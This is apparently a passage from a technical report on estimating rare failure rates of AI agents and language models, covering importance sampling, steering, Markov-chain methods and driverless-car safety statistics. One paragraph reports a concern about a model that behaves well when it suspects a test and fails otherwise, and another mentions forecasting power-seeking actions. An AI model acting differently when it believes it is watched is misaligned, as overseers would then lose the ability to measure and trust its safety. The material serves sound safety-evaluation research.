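A partial story can be saved as text, but an agent also changes files, databases and accounts, so the evaluator has to save all of these at each checkpoint and restore them for every copy. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) show in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* that this is practical in simulated customer service. They save the conversation, the agent's state and the state of its tools before each user message, and later resume from there with a different message. With eight full conversations and four resumed ones, they found 16.2 failures per 100,000 tokens of agent output, compared with 13.6 for twelve full conversations.

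The method finds failures but doesn't measure how often they happen. At each branch, it generates three possible replies from the simulated user and picks the one least like the original, and it doesn't weight the resulting runs to correct for this. Unusual replies are therefore more common in the test than in real use, so the share of runs that fail is a poor estimate of the real rate. To estimate that rate, the evaluator would have to let the simulated user reply as it normally does.

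The copies also need fresh randomness. If the evaluator restores the random seed along with everything else, or if the agent always picks its most likely next step, 20 copies of a run may do the same thing and count as one. The environment needs fresh randomness too. Whether the backups work is usually settled before the run begins, so all copies of a run have the same backups, and the last stage of the cleanup example would provide at most 50 separate observations of the backups instead of 1,000. The evaluator could randomly draw new backups for each copy, but only from deployments that match what the agent has already seen, including the credential it found.

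A usable measure of progress is probably the hardest requirement. Counting the errors so far is simple, but it has the same weakness as the harm score, because all runs look alike until the first error. Activations might give an earlier warning, but an outside evaluator usually can't see them in a commercial model. Another possible starting point is *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), which compares successful and failed runs of web agents on the same task and finds the last state they shared before diverging. An evaluator could group runs by whether they had passed such a point and which way they went. Finding such points requires failed runs, so for a disaster nobody has yet observed, the evaluator would have to use near misses or the first of the four errors instead.

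## Importance sampling of several required words in one text

Importance sampling changes the agent so that it fails more often, then corrects the failure count for the change. Statisticians call the altered agent the proposal. The evaluator has to know how probable each action was under both the original agent and the proposal, but doesn't have to save environments or judge progress halfway through a run. Splitting requires both of these because it copies the runs that seem to be heading for a failure, without changing the agent.

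Suppose the agent in the cleanup example skips confirmation in 5% of runs, and the evaluator alters it to skip in 50%. Skipping is now ten times as common, so each run where it happens counts as a tenth of a run. If the evaluator also raises the wrong-system rate from 5% to 50%, a run with both errors counts as a hundredth. If the errors are independent, the altered agent causes 500 disasters in a million runs instead of 5. The evaluator would then see about ten disasters in 20,000 runs. Each has a weight of 0.01, so the estimated rate is 10 × 0.01 / 20,000, which equals the original 5 in a million.

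### The estimate and its weights

Let p(y) be the probability that the original agent produces a particular run y, and q(y) the probability that the proposal does. Let F(y) be 1 if the run ends in the failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate μ is the sum of p(y)F(y) over all possible runs, and multiplying and dividing by q(y) leaves it unchanged:

μ = Σ p(y)F(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × F(y)

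The right-hand side is an average over runs from the proposal. To estimate it, the evaluator draws N such runs, gives each a weight w(y) = p(y)/q(y), adds up the weights of the runs that failed and divides by N. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every failing run that the original agent can.

The ideal proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as the original agent does:

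q*(y) = p(y)F(y)/μ

Every run then has a weight of exactly μ, so a single run would give the right answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing μ, but it shows what to aim for. A good proposal fails often, and it raises the probability of every failing run by about the same factor. Yang and colleagues divide the squared relative error of the estimate along these lines:

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

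Here r is the share of the proposal's runs that fail, and D measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of the failing runs. If half of the runs fail and D is zero, 100 runs give a relative error of 10%. If D is 9 instead, the same error takes 1,900 runs.

A language model writes one token at a time, so a text's weight is a product with one ratio for each token:

w(y) = p(y₁)/q(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁)/q(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂)/q(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

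Each ratio uses the probability of a token given everything before it, so the method does not assume that errors are independent. If an agent on the wrong system is more likely to skip confirmation, its token probabilities at that point reflect this.

An agent's run also contains responses from its environment, such as error messages and lists of files. By the chain rule, the probability of the whole run is the product of the agent's probabilities for its own tokens and the environment's probabilities for its responses. If the evaluator has altered only the agent, the environment's probabilities are the same in p(y) and q(y), so they cancel in the ratio p(y)/q(y). The evaluator therefore has to be able to run the environment, but doesn't need to know the probabilities of its responses. Angell and colleagues give the equivalent formula for a conversation with a simulated user.

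The drawback is that rare conditions in the environment stay rare. In the cleanup example, the credential is over-broad in 1 run in 10 and the backups are unusable in 1 in 50. Even an agent that always picks the wrong system and never asks for confirmation would cause the disaster in only 1 run in 500. The evaluator can also alter the environment, for instance by making the backups unusable in half of the runs and multiplying the weight of those runs by 0.02/0.5, or 0.04. This requires knowing the true rate of unusable backups.

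### How the weights collapse

Small changes at each token add up. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, which means that the two models' probabilities typically differ by about 10%. Variances add, so after n tokens the logarithm of the weight has a variance of 0.01n. If it is roughly normally distributed, the effective share of the sample is

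(average weight)² / (average squared weight) = exp(−0.01n)

The effective share is the number of equally weighted samples that would carry the same information as the unequally weighted ones, divided by the actual number of samples. It is about 37% after 100 tokens and about 0.005% after 1,000 tokens, when a million samples carry as much information as 45 equally weighted ones.

The weights still average 1, but after 1,000 tokens the median weight is only 0.007, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples carry half of the total weight. An evaluator who draws a few hundred samples will usually get none of these, so the estimate is usually much too low, even though the method is unbiased.

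This calculation describes random drift. A change that raises the probability of every failing run by the same factor does no harm, however large it is, because the failing runs keep equal weights. Changing a model that precisely is difficult, and more so for models that reason before they answer, because the reasoning is part of the sampled text. Angell and colleagues include the reasoning tokens in the weight even when only the final answer determines whether the output was harmful.

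### Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues make the proposal by changing the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. They call their method Iterative Unalignment. It repeats these steps 300 times:

1. The current proposal, which starts as a copy of the original model, writes 128 texts.
2. A formula called the guide scores each text. If the failure is that a certain word appears, the score is the average log-probability of that word over all positions, whether or not the model wrote it.
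3. A penalty measures how far the proposal has drifted from the original model. At each position it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token.
4. The training program changes the parameters slightly to increase the score minus λ times the penalty.
5. It then adjusts λ according to how uneven the weights have become.

Afterwards the researchers freeze the proposal, draw fresh texts from it and calculate the weighted estimate.

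The guide is necessary because the early batches almost never contain the failure, so counting failures doesn't show which way to change the parameters. But the model always assigns some probability to the word, and the program can calculate which small changes would raise that probability, so training doesn't need any examples of the failure.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the original, the average of log(q/p) over the proposal's choices. This divergence depends most on texts that the proposal produces often, so a batch gives a steadier estimate of it than of D, the quantity in the error formula. D is harder to estimate because it depends most on failing texts that the proposal hardly ever produces, and these are usually missing from the batch. The researchers also tried applying the penalty only to failing texts, but this worked worse because the early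 rounds then had no penalty.

No fixed value of λ worked well. When λ was too small, the proposal concentrated on a few easy ways of producing the word, and the estimate was far too low. When λ was too large, the word stayed rare. The program therefore raises λ when the effective share of the sample falls below a target and lowers it when the share rises above the target. While fewer than a tenth of the texts contain the failure, the program computes this share from the weights of the whole batch and uses a target of 0.5%. After that, it computes the share from the failing texts only and uses a target of 10%.

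### A guide for one of the errors

A formula that scores how close an agent is to the whole cleanup disaster would be hard to write, but Yang and colleagues argue that a guide for one necessary condition can be enough. Their example is an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. Every such failure includes a delete command, so a guide that makes delete commands more likely makes all of these failures more likely. It also produces more deletions that the system blocks for lack of permission, but these count as zero in the estimate and only waste samples. A guide for one particular way of deleting data would be riskier, because it could leave out failures that happen another way.

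Making one condition more likely can raise the failure rate only by a limited factor. At best, the proposal makes the condition certain and changes nothing else, which multiplies the failure rate by 1 over the condition's own rate, so a rarer condition allows a larger increase. Making the wrong-system error certain would raise the rate of the cleanup disaster from 5 to 100 in a million, which is still rare.

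In a preliminary test, the researchers trained a proposal to write the word "connect" and used it to estimate the rates of five events. The error was smallest for "connect" alone and grew when the event required more words or allowed other words in place of "connect". According to their published rates, about 2.3% of texts that contain "connect" also contain "the" and "was", so a perfect proposal for "connect" alone would raise the rate of all three words appearing together from 3.72 in a million to 2.3%.

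### Three words in ten tokens

Yang and colleagues tested their method on conjunctive events, which require several things to happen in the same text. They used GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters. The model continues "Once upon a time" for ten tokens, and the event occurs if three given words all appear, in any order. This event is harmless, but the researchers could calculate its true rate.

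To estimate how often all three words appear in one text, the researchers generated 512,000 ordinary texts. Whenever exactly one of the words was still missing, they recorded the model's probability of writing it next, instead of waiting to see whether it did. For the rarest set of words, this gave the rate with a standard error of about 9%. An evaluator might use the same approach for the last error in an agent's run. Once the agent has the wrong system and an over-broad credential, the evaluator could record the probability that its next command deletes the data without asking. This would work only if the choice depends on a few tokens.

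The table gives the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate.

| Words required, in any order | Rate per million texts | Plain samples | Samples from the proposal | Gain in samples | Gain including training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 6,573 | 455 | 256 | 1.8 | 0.007 |
| the, was, people | 505 | 5,927 | 384 | 15 | 0.09 |
| a, the, king | 198 | 15,118 | 384 | 39 | 0.23 |
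| the, was, village | 81 | 37,162 | 640 | 58 | 0.56 |
| the, was, connect | 3.72 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 196 | 11.3 |

Accuracy within a factor of ten is a loose standard. Plain sampling meets it once it has a 95% chance of finding at least one example, which takes about three expected occurrences by the 3/n rule. At a rate of 3.72 in a million, 804,821 samples give 3.0 expected occurrences.

The reported gains imply that training took about five minutes for each set of words on one graphics processor. Plain sampling needed about two seconds for the most common set, so the new method took almost 150 times as long. For the rarest set, plain sampling needed about an hour. By these figures, the two methods take the same time when a set occurs at a rate of roughly 45 in a million, and training saves time only for rarer sets.

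The method did much better when the words had to appear in a fixed order, with other words allowed in between. The sequence "the", "was", "connect" occurs in 1.25 of every million texts. Estimating this rate took 1,152 samples instead of 2.4 million, which is about 2,090 times fewer, or 35 times fewer when training is counted. Single words were easier still. For ten words with rates between 0.01 and 0.1 in a million, the proposal needed about 350 samples on average, compared with about 87 million for plain sampling.

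Free order is harder because three words can appear in six orders, and the proposal has to raise the probability of each order by about the same factor. If it raises one much more than the rest, the few sampled texts with the other orders get very large weights. Some of the gap may also come from a cruder guide for free order. That guide scored all three words at every position, including those already in the text, while the fixed-order guide scored only the next required word until it appeared, then the one after it.

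Some orders are also much more common than others. Only 7% of the texts with "the", "was" and "village" have them in that order, probably because "the village was" is a more natural phrase. Similarly, an evaluator who assumed that an agent's errors always come in one order could miss most of the risk.

These results don't show how wrong the independence assumption would have been. The researchers give a separate rate for only one of the three words in the rarest set, "connect", at 159 in a million, so the product of the three rates is unknown. The Fréchet ceiling, which is the lowest of the three rates, is at most 159 in a million, about 43 times the joint rate.

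### Steered models and Markov chains

Angell and colleagues build their proposal by steering the model instead of training it. They average the model's internal activations over examples of safe and unsafe text, then add the difference between the two averages to its activations as it writes. To limit the weights, they mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's. No token's ratio can exceed 1/α, where α is the original model's share of the mixture. They can also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, which makes every later ratio 1. This suits harmful questions because the first words of the response often determine whether the model refuses.

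The tests covered 313 harmful questions and five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Steered sampling generally matched the plain sampling estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the plain estimate is based on about one harmful answer, so the check is weak for the rarest failures.

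The estimated rate of harmful answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. For the model Phi-4, the estimate for one question was 5 in a trillion, but the highest rate among 25 paraphrases was 1.5 in 1,000. Even an accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to deployment, where users phrase the same request in many ways. The rate of 5 in a trillion is also too small to check by plain sampling, and it could be an underestimate if the proposal missed some kinds of harmful answer.

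Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, revise a model's texts without changing the model. Their program cuts a finished story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result with a probability that depends on a score. Repeating this produces a Markov chain of stories that gradually shifts towards high scores. The researchers run chains that favour high scores to different degrees, then reweight the stories to recover the rates at which the model would normally produce them.

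One study used 100-token stories from a model with 8 million parameters and scored how hard each was to read. Its sampling chains reached stories far rarer than any in 4.2 million ordinary samples. Some of the least readable stories consisted mostly of one syllable repeated dozens of times, and the model gave these a surprisingly high probability. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the estimates for the rarest stories by almost 100%, so those estimates are probably right only to an order of magnitude. An outside evaluator could use the basic method on a commercial model, because it requires only the model's outputs.

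Yang and colleagues tried this method on five single words, using their own guide as the score and 128,000 texts for each word. The chains gave an estimate of 600 in a million for a word with a true rate of 616, and 7.4 in a million for a word with a true rate of 11.5. For three rarer words, with rates from 1.8 down to 0.014 in a million, the chains never produced the word, so the estimate was zero. Chains can pass the standard test of convergence without ever reaching the event. Iterative Unalignment came within 36% of the true rate for all five words. Yang and colleagues developed Iterative Unalignment themselves and didn't tune the chains to each word, so a better setup might narrow the gap.

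### Rare inputs and model internals

A failure can also be rare because few inputs cause it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the random-text test that Parulekar and Liu later used, in which the rare event is that a particular token becomes the model's top prediction. Wu and Hilton's proposals change the input instead of the model. One raises the frequency of tokens that make the event more likely, treating each position separately. The other revises the whole input one token at a time, so it can find tokens that work only in combination, and it did better on the larger models.

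With 65,536 model calls per estimate, both kinds of importance sampling beat methods that extrapolate from the model's activations, and those methods beat plain sampling. But Wu and Hilton first rescaled each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which an evaluator wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu scored the estimates without this step and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

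Zeros like these are the main argument for looking inside the model, because any sampling method has to find a failure before it can count one. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into a 256-bit number. Finding an input that produces a chosen number is practically impossible, but it is easy to estimate how often inputs produce that number by treating the output as random.

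The Alignment Research Center proposes to do something similar for neural networks. An evaluator would approximate the activations in one layer with a simple distribution, such as a multivariate normal, calculate what that distribution becomes in the next layer, and continue to the output. The final distribution could give some probability to a failure that nobody has produced. The center is especially concerned about a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test but occasionally fails to recognize one, perhaps too rarely for testers to catch. The estimate wouldn't have to be precise, because a model that sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe would do so far more often than one that could only cause it by accident.

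The calculation replaces the search for failures with assumptions about how activations vary together, and a wrong assumption could cause the same large errors as multiplying component error rates. According to Parulekar and Liu, this kind of calculation has now outperformed plain sampling in networks with random parameters, including for rare events. Trained language models have much more complicated structure, and importance sampling remains more practical for them.

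### Failures that the proposal never produces

The worst problem with importance sampling is that it can give a stable estimate that is much too low. Suppose the cleanup agent causes 5 disasters in a million runs, 1 by typing a delete command and 4 through an infrastructure program such as Terraform. The evaluator's guide covers only typed commands. Under the resulting proposal, the agent deletes the data with a typed command in half of its runs, but through the infrastructure program in only 1 run in 10 million.

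In 1,000 runs, the evaluator sees about 500 disasters, each with a weight of 2 in a million. The estimate is 1 in a million, with an apparent error of about 3%, and repeating the procedure gives the same answer. There is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the 1,000 runs include the other kind of disaster. If one did, its weight would be 40 and the estimate would jump to about 40,000 in a million. These rare jumps, which almost no evaluator would see, make the method unbiased.

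The usual diagnostics look excellent. All the failing runs have the same weight, so their effective share is 100%. The weights of all the runs, including the harmless ones, should average 1, and they do, because the missing disasters contribute only 4 millionths of that average. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the effective share can't show whether a proposal covers failures nobody has seen, and they use it only to adjust λ. The penalty also can't restore a route that the guide has left out. They could check the estimates in their own tests against known rates, but nobody has such rates for an agent.

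Drawing a tenth of the runs from the original agent would help a little. If the evaluator calculates the weights for the mixture, none can exceed 10, so the estimate can't jump as far. But the missed route would be just as hard to find as with plain sampling.

A more informative check uses failures found elsewhere. If testers have manually made the same agent fail, or if replaying a near miss has produced a disaster, the evaluator can calculate p(y)/q(y) for that run. If its weight is 40 when all the sampled failures have weights of 2 in a million, the proposal has missed a route to failure. The check works only for routes that someone has found, but it needs just one example of each. It would also be sensible to train several proposals with different guides and investigate any large disagreement between their estimates.

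### From ten tokens to an agent's run

The longest texts that Yang and colleagues tested had 50 tokens. For single words with rates between 1 and 10 in 100 million, estimates took about 350 samples with GPT-2 Small at 10 tokens and about 1,100 at 50. With Gemma-2, which has 2.6 billion parameters, they took about 1,450 at 10 tokens. These increases are fairly modest, but an agent's run can contain tens of thousands of tokens, and today's leading models are far larger. If random drift were spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, its standard deviation would have to stay below 0.007 per token to keep the effective sample size above a tenth of the samples drawn.

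It may be more practical to alter the agent only at a few decisions, such as whether to ask for confirmation, and let the original model write everything else. If three decisions take 20 tokens each, only those 60 tokens affect the weight. But the evaluator would have to recognize the decisions as they come up, and might miss one that leads to the disaster by an unexpected route.

Iterative Unalignment and steering also need the model's parameters, which most outside evaluators can't get. Angell and colleagues tested only single responses from models that don't reason before answering, and nobody has shown that either method works on long agent runs with tools.

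It is also harder to tell whether a run has failed. A program can check whether a text contains three words, but evaluators often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If that model wrongly flags 1 harmless run in 10,000, false alarms will add about 100 in a million to the estimate, which is 20 times a true rate of 5 in a million, however good the proposal is. The cleanup disaster is easier to judge because ordinary code can check whether the customers' data still exist and whether a backup restores them.

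## Driverless cars and the limits of testing by mileage

Driverless cars are the AI agents with the longest record of plain sampling, and their worst failures are easy to recognize. In 2016, when Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* calculated how many miles it would take to show that such cars are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

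This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were actually 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at all. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove the cars were safe through test driving alone before selling them to the public.

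### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the national rate from 2013, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo would have been slightly short of the 275 million miles needed to meet the 95% standard. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category, and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

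A test of driverless cars may not need 11 billion miles, because that figure assumes they are only slightly safer than human drivers. If the cars cut deaths by 80%, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that their death rate is below that of human drivers.

Less severe crashes happen often enough to support more conclusions. The table compares the number of crashes Waymo's cars had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

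| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury, at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Any injury, pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Any injury, cyclist hit | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Any injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Serious injury or death, all types | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed, secondary crash | 30 | 19 | not significant |
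| Airbag deployed, head-on | 13 | 9 | not significant |

The record leaves little doubt that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes at intersections, but it can't show whether they have fewer head-on crashes that set off an airbag. There were nine of those when 13 were expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The human figures for injuries include an upward adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without it, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers had, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than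 the human rate. Waymo's own data show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a longer period and a different kind of crash.

Two limits matter more for estimating rare failures. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare separately. It also pools miles from all versions of the software. Waymo argues, correctly, that splitting them by version would leave too little data to analyse, but miles driven by an old version may not reflect how a new one drives.

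### Several cars in the same closure

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from state freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway driving in its other markets (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

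The cars had made this kind of mistake before. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists 13 cases in which a car entered a freeway construction zone, with one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. In May, the cars drove between the cones that marked the closed lane. According to the report, the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The report estimates that all 3,871 recalled vehicles had the defect.

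Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so a fleet of thousands behaves more like one driver than like thousands of independent drivers. If one car misreads a road closure, the next car to arrive will probably misread it too. A person might also misread it, but seven unrelated drivers would be much less likely to do so on the same day.

This clustering makes the count a less precise estimate of the underlying rate. If the 13 entries were independent, the count would have a standard error of about √13, or 3.6. Treating each date as one event raises the standard error to √(1² + 5² + 7²), or about 8.7. The 13 entries then provide about as much information about the rate as 2.3 independent ones.

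Clustering also makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety. If fatal failures came in groups of 4.3 on average, as these entries did, the groups would be 4.3 times rarer than single deaths at the same death rate, so a fleet could go much longer without seeing any. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would become about 1.2 billion. Deaths may cluster less than wrong turns into a closed lane, since a company would probably stop its cars after the first death, but the original calculation does not account for clustering.

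Shared software lets a company correct every car at once. Waymo updated all the affected vehicles between 16 and 29 June, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. In a separate case, the regulator is investigating whether an update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of those violations came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). An evaluator who assumes a fix worked and discards the earlier failures can therefore badly underestimate the failure rate.

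Entering a closed lane is a near miss of the kind nuclear engineers call a precursor. To hurt someone, the car also has to meet a worker or a machine and fail to stop. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 autumn incidents. Even if those incidents were independent, they would only show that the chance of a collision is below 24% per entry. Miles driven are also a poor denominator for the rate of entries, because a car can cover millions of miles of open freeway without encountering a closure. The company needs to know how often its cars enter the closed lane when they encounter one.

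### Failure rates too low to test

Software researchers had reached Kalra and Paddock's conclusion more than 20 years earlier, for systems with much stricter targets. A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such rates, and pointed out that testing can't confirm the rate of a single system either. By the 3/n rule, confirming the aircraft target would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take about 340 years.

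Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, and the evaluator started with no idea of its failure rate, treating every rate as equally plausible. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is then

t / (t + s)

A system that has run for any period without a failure has an even chance of getting through another period of the same length, and about a 1 in 11 chance of getting through one ten times as long. Most deployments last far longer than the tests before them, so a failure-free test alone can't justify much confidence. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who claims an extremely low failure rate must be relying mostly on other evidence, such as the quality of the design.

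Conservative Bayesian methods make that reliance explicit. One of the researchers who applied them to driverless cars objects, in a mailing-list post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that Kalra and Paddock considered only the miles a car had driven. Nobody would put a car on the road without earlier reasons to think it safe, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to those reasons.

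In a simple version, the evaluator states one prior belief, a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some low value ε. The goal is to become confident that the rate is no higher than p, which is larger than ε. The evaluator doesn't have to say how likely every other rate is, because the method assumes whatever would make the clean record least reassuring. This means putting all of the favourable probability at ε and the rest just above p. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

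θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

If p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of that, the number of miles without a death depends heavily on θ.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles for 95% confidence that it is no worse than human | Miles for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million | 244 million |
| 50% | 300 million | 468 million |
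| 10% | 524 million | 692 million |

Good prior evidence can reduce the driving required to less than a third of Kalra and Paddock's figure, while weak prior evidence raises it to nearly twice that figure. If the evaluator has evidence only that the rate is no worse than human, so that ε equals p, no amount of clean driving raises the guaranteed confidence. This is because the cars that are worse than human might all have a rate only just above the human one, and the miles would barely distinguish them from those that are not.

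This is a fair reply to the claim that testing is hopeless, but it leaves the difficulty of justifying θ, the earlier confidence. The post says that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on that confidence. For an AI agent, 90% confidence before deployment would have to come from evidence such as permission settings, replayed near misses and tests of each safeguard. The evaluator also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice, as would happen if they chose θ after looking at the clean runs.

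### Making simulated traffic more dangerous

Simulation can supply some of that earlier evidence. Like real driving, ordinary simulated driving is mostly uneventful, so researchers use importance sampling with a proposal distribution that generates more dangerous traffic.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), Matthew O'Kelly, Aman Sinha and colleagues altered the traffic around a simulated car on a highway. They first trained a model of ordinary drivers on recordings of real highway traffic. Their program then ran batches of simulations, found the ones that came closest to a crash, and shifted the settings of the other drivers towards those cases. After several rounds, it used the shifted settings as the proposal. This took 2 to 20 times fewer simulations than plain sampling.

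In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Jonathan Uesato, Ananya Kumar and colleagues studied agents that fail too rarely for testers to learn which situations are dangerous for them. Earlier versions from the same training process fail much more often, so they trained a neural network on those failures to predict which starting conditions would make the agent fail. They then tested the final version mostly on the conditions with a high predicted risk. In simulated driving and simulated humanoid control, they estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than with plain sampling.

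A company could do the same with records of its weaker agents, which it often has. This speeds up testing only if the final agent fails in roughly the same situations as its predecessors. If training has removed the old weaknesses and introduced a new one, the network will direct the tests to the wrong situations, and the estimate will probably be too low, as it was when the cleanup agent's guide left out Terraform.

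The largest gains came from Shuo Feng, Haowei Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the vehicles around the car being tested to choose when to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Crashes depend on a few critical moments in a long drive, so the researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, with simulated vehicles added to what the car perceived. The tests ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic.

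All three methods estimate the failure rate in a simulated world, so their accuracy depends on events happening there as often as they do in reality. O'Kelly's team needs a correct model of how ordinary drivers behave, Feng's team needs the correct probability of each dangerous move, and Uesato's team needs to know how often each starting condition occurs. Suppose a crash happens only at a certain kind of lane closure, which cars meet once in 100,000 miles but the simulator produces once in a million. The estimate for that crash will be ten times too low, however many simulations the evaluator runs.

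Road data can reveal errors like this. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The 2026 road record is consistent with these results, with about 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. This is only a rough check, because the simulation covered only fatal crashes in one city. Reconstructed human crashes also can't include mistakes that people rarely make, such as a series of cars driving between the same cones.

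The freeway incidents are a less favourable check. Waymo evaluates each new release against acceptance criteria before using it, so the June update presumably passed, yet cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn. A stricter check would be for Waymo to publish a predicted rate for each type of incident before a release, then compare it with the actual rate on the road. Sudden braking and minor contacts are the best incidents to start with, because they are common enough to show within weeks whether the simulator is roughly right. If it gets minor contacts wrong, its estimates for fatal crashes deserve little trust, though those estimates could be wrong even if it predicts minor contacts well.

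### Extrapolating from a small test of a language model

Language models have no equivalent of a traffic model that could list every dangerous question users might ask. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead use the worst results from a small test to predict how bad the worst result will be when many more people use the model.

Their method relies on the fact that some queries are much more likely than others to produce a given harmful answer. They call a query's chance of doing so its elicitation probability, p. An evaluator can often estimate p even when it is tiny. For a fixed piece of harmful text, for example, the evaluator can compute p directly from the model's token probabilities. The evaluator can then learn about the tail from a test of 1,000 queries even if none of them produces a harmful answer.

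The evaluator converts each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities and rises as p rises. The evaluator then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line relating score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. To forecast the worst of a million queries, the evaluator extends the line to the score that only one query in a million should reach.

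The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of cases above a given score falls in roughly a straight line. In terms of the original probabilities, the worst of n queries then follows

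−ln p ≈ c × n^(−k)

where the fitted line determines c and k.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in a billion, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in a million. The exponent falls from 9 to 6, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two thirds. The forecast is then 1 in 10,000 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for the worst of a million. A failure that looks negligible in a test of 1,000 queries would probably appear if a few dozen people sent the worst of a million queries.

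Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against results from sets of queries up to 1,000 times the size of the original test. The behaviours they forecast included giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. Most forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is good enough to warn a company that a failure will appear after launch, but too rough to distinguish 5 disasters in a million runs from 50.

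The error arises partly because the line depends on only ten queries, so the forecasts are sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test. In the example above, the worst of a million queries would have a probability of about 1 in 20 if the true multiplier were 0.6 instead of two thirds, and about 1 in 340 if it were 0.75. Either multiplier could look reasonable with ten noisy points.

The extrapolation fails when the tail beyond the test doesn't follow the pattern seen in the test. This can happen if real users ask different kinds of questions from the testers, or if people deliberately search for queries that trigger failures. It can also happen without any change in users, when a rare group of cases fails for a different reason.

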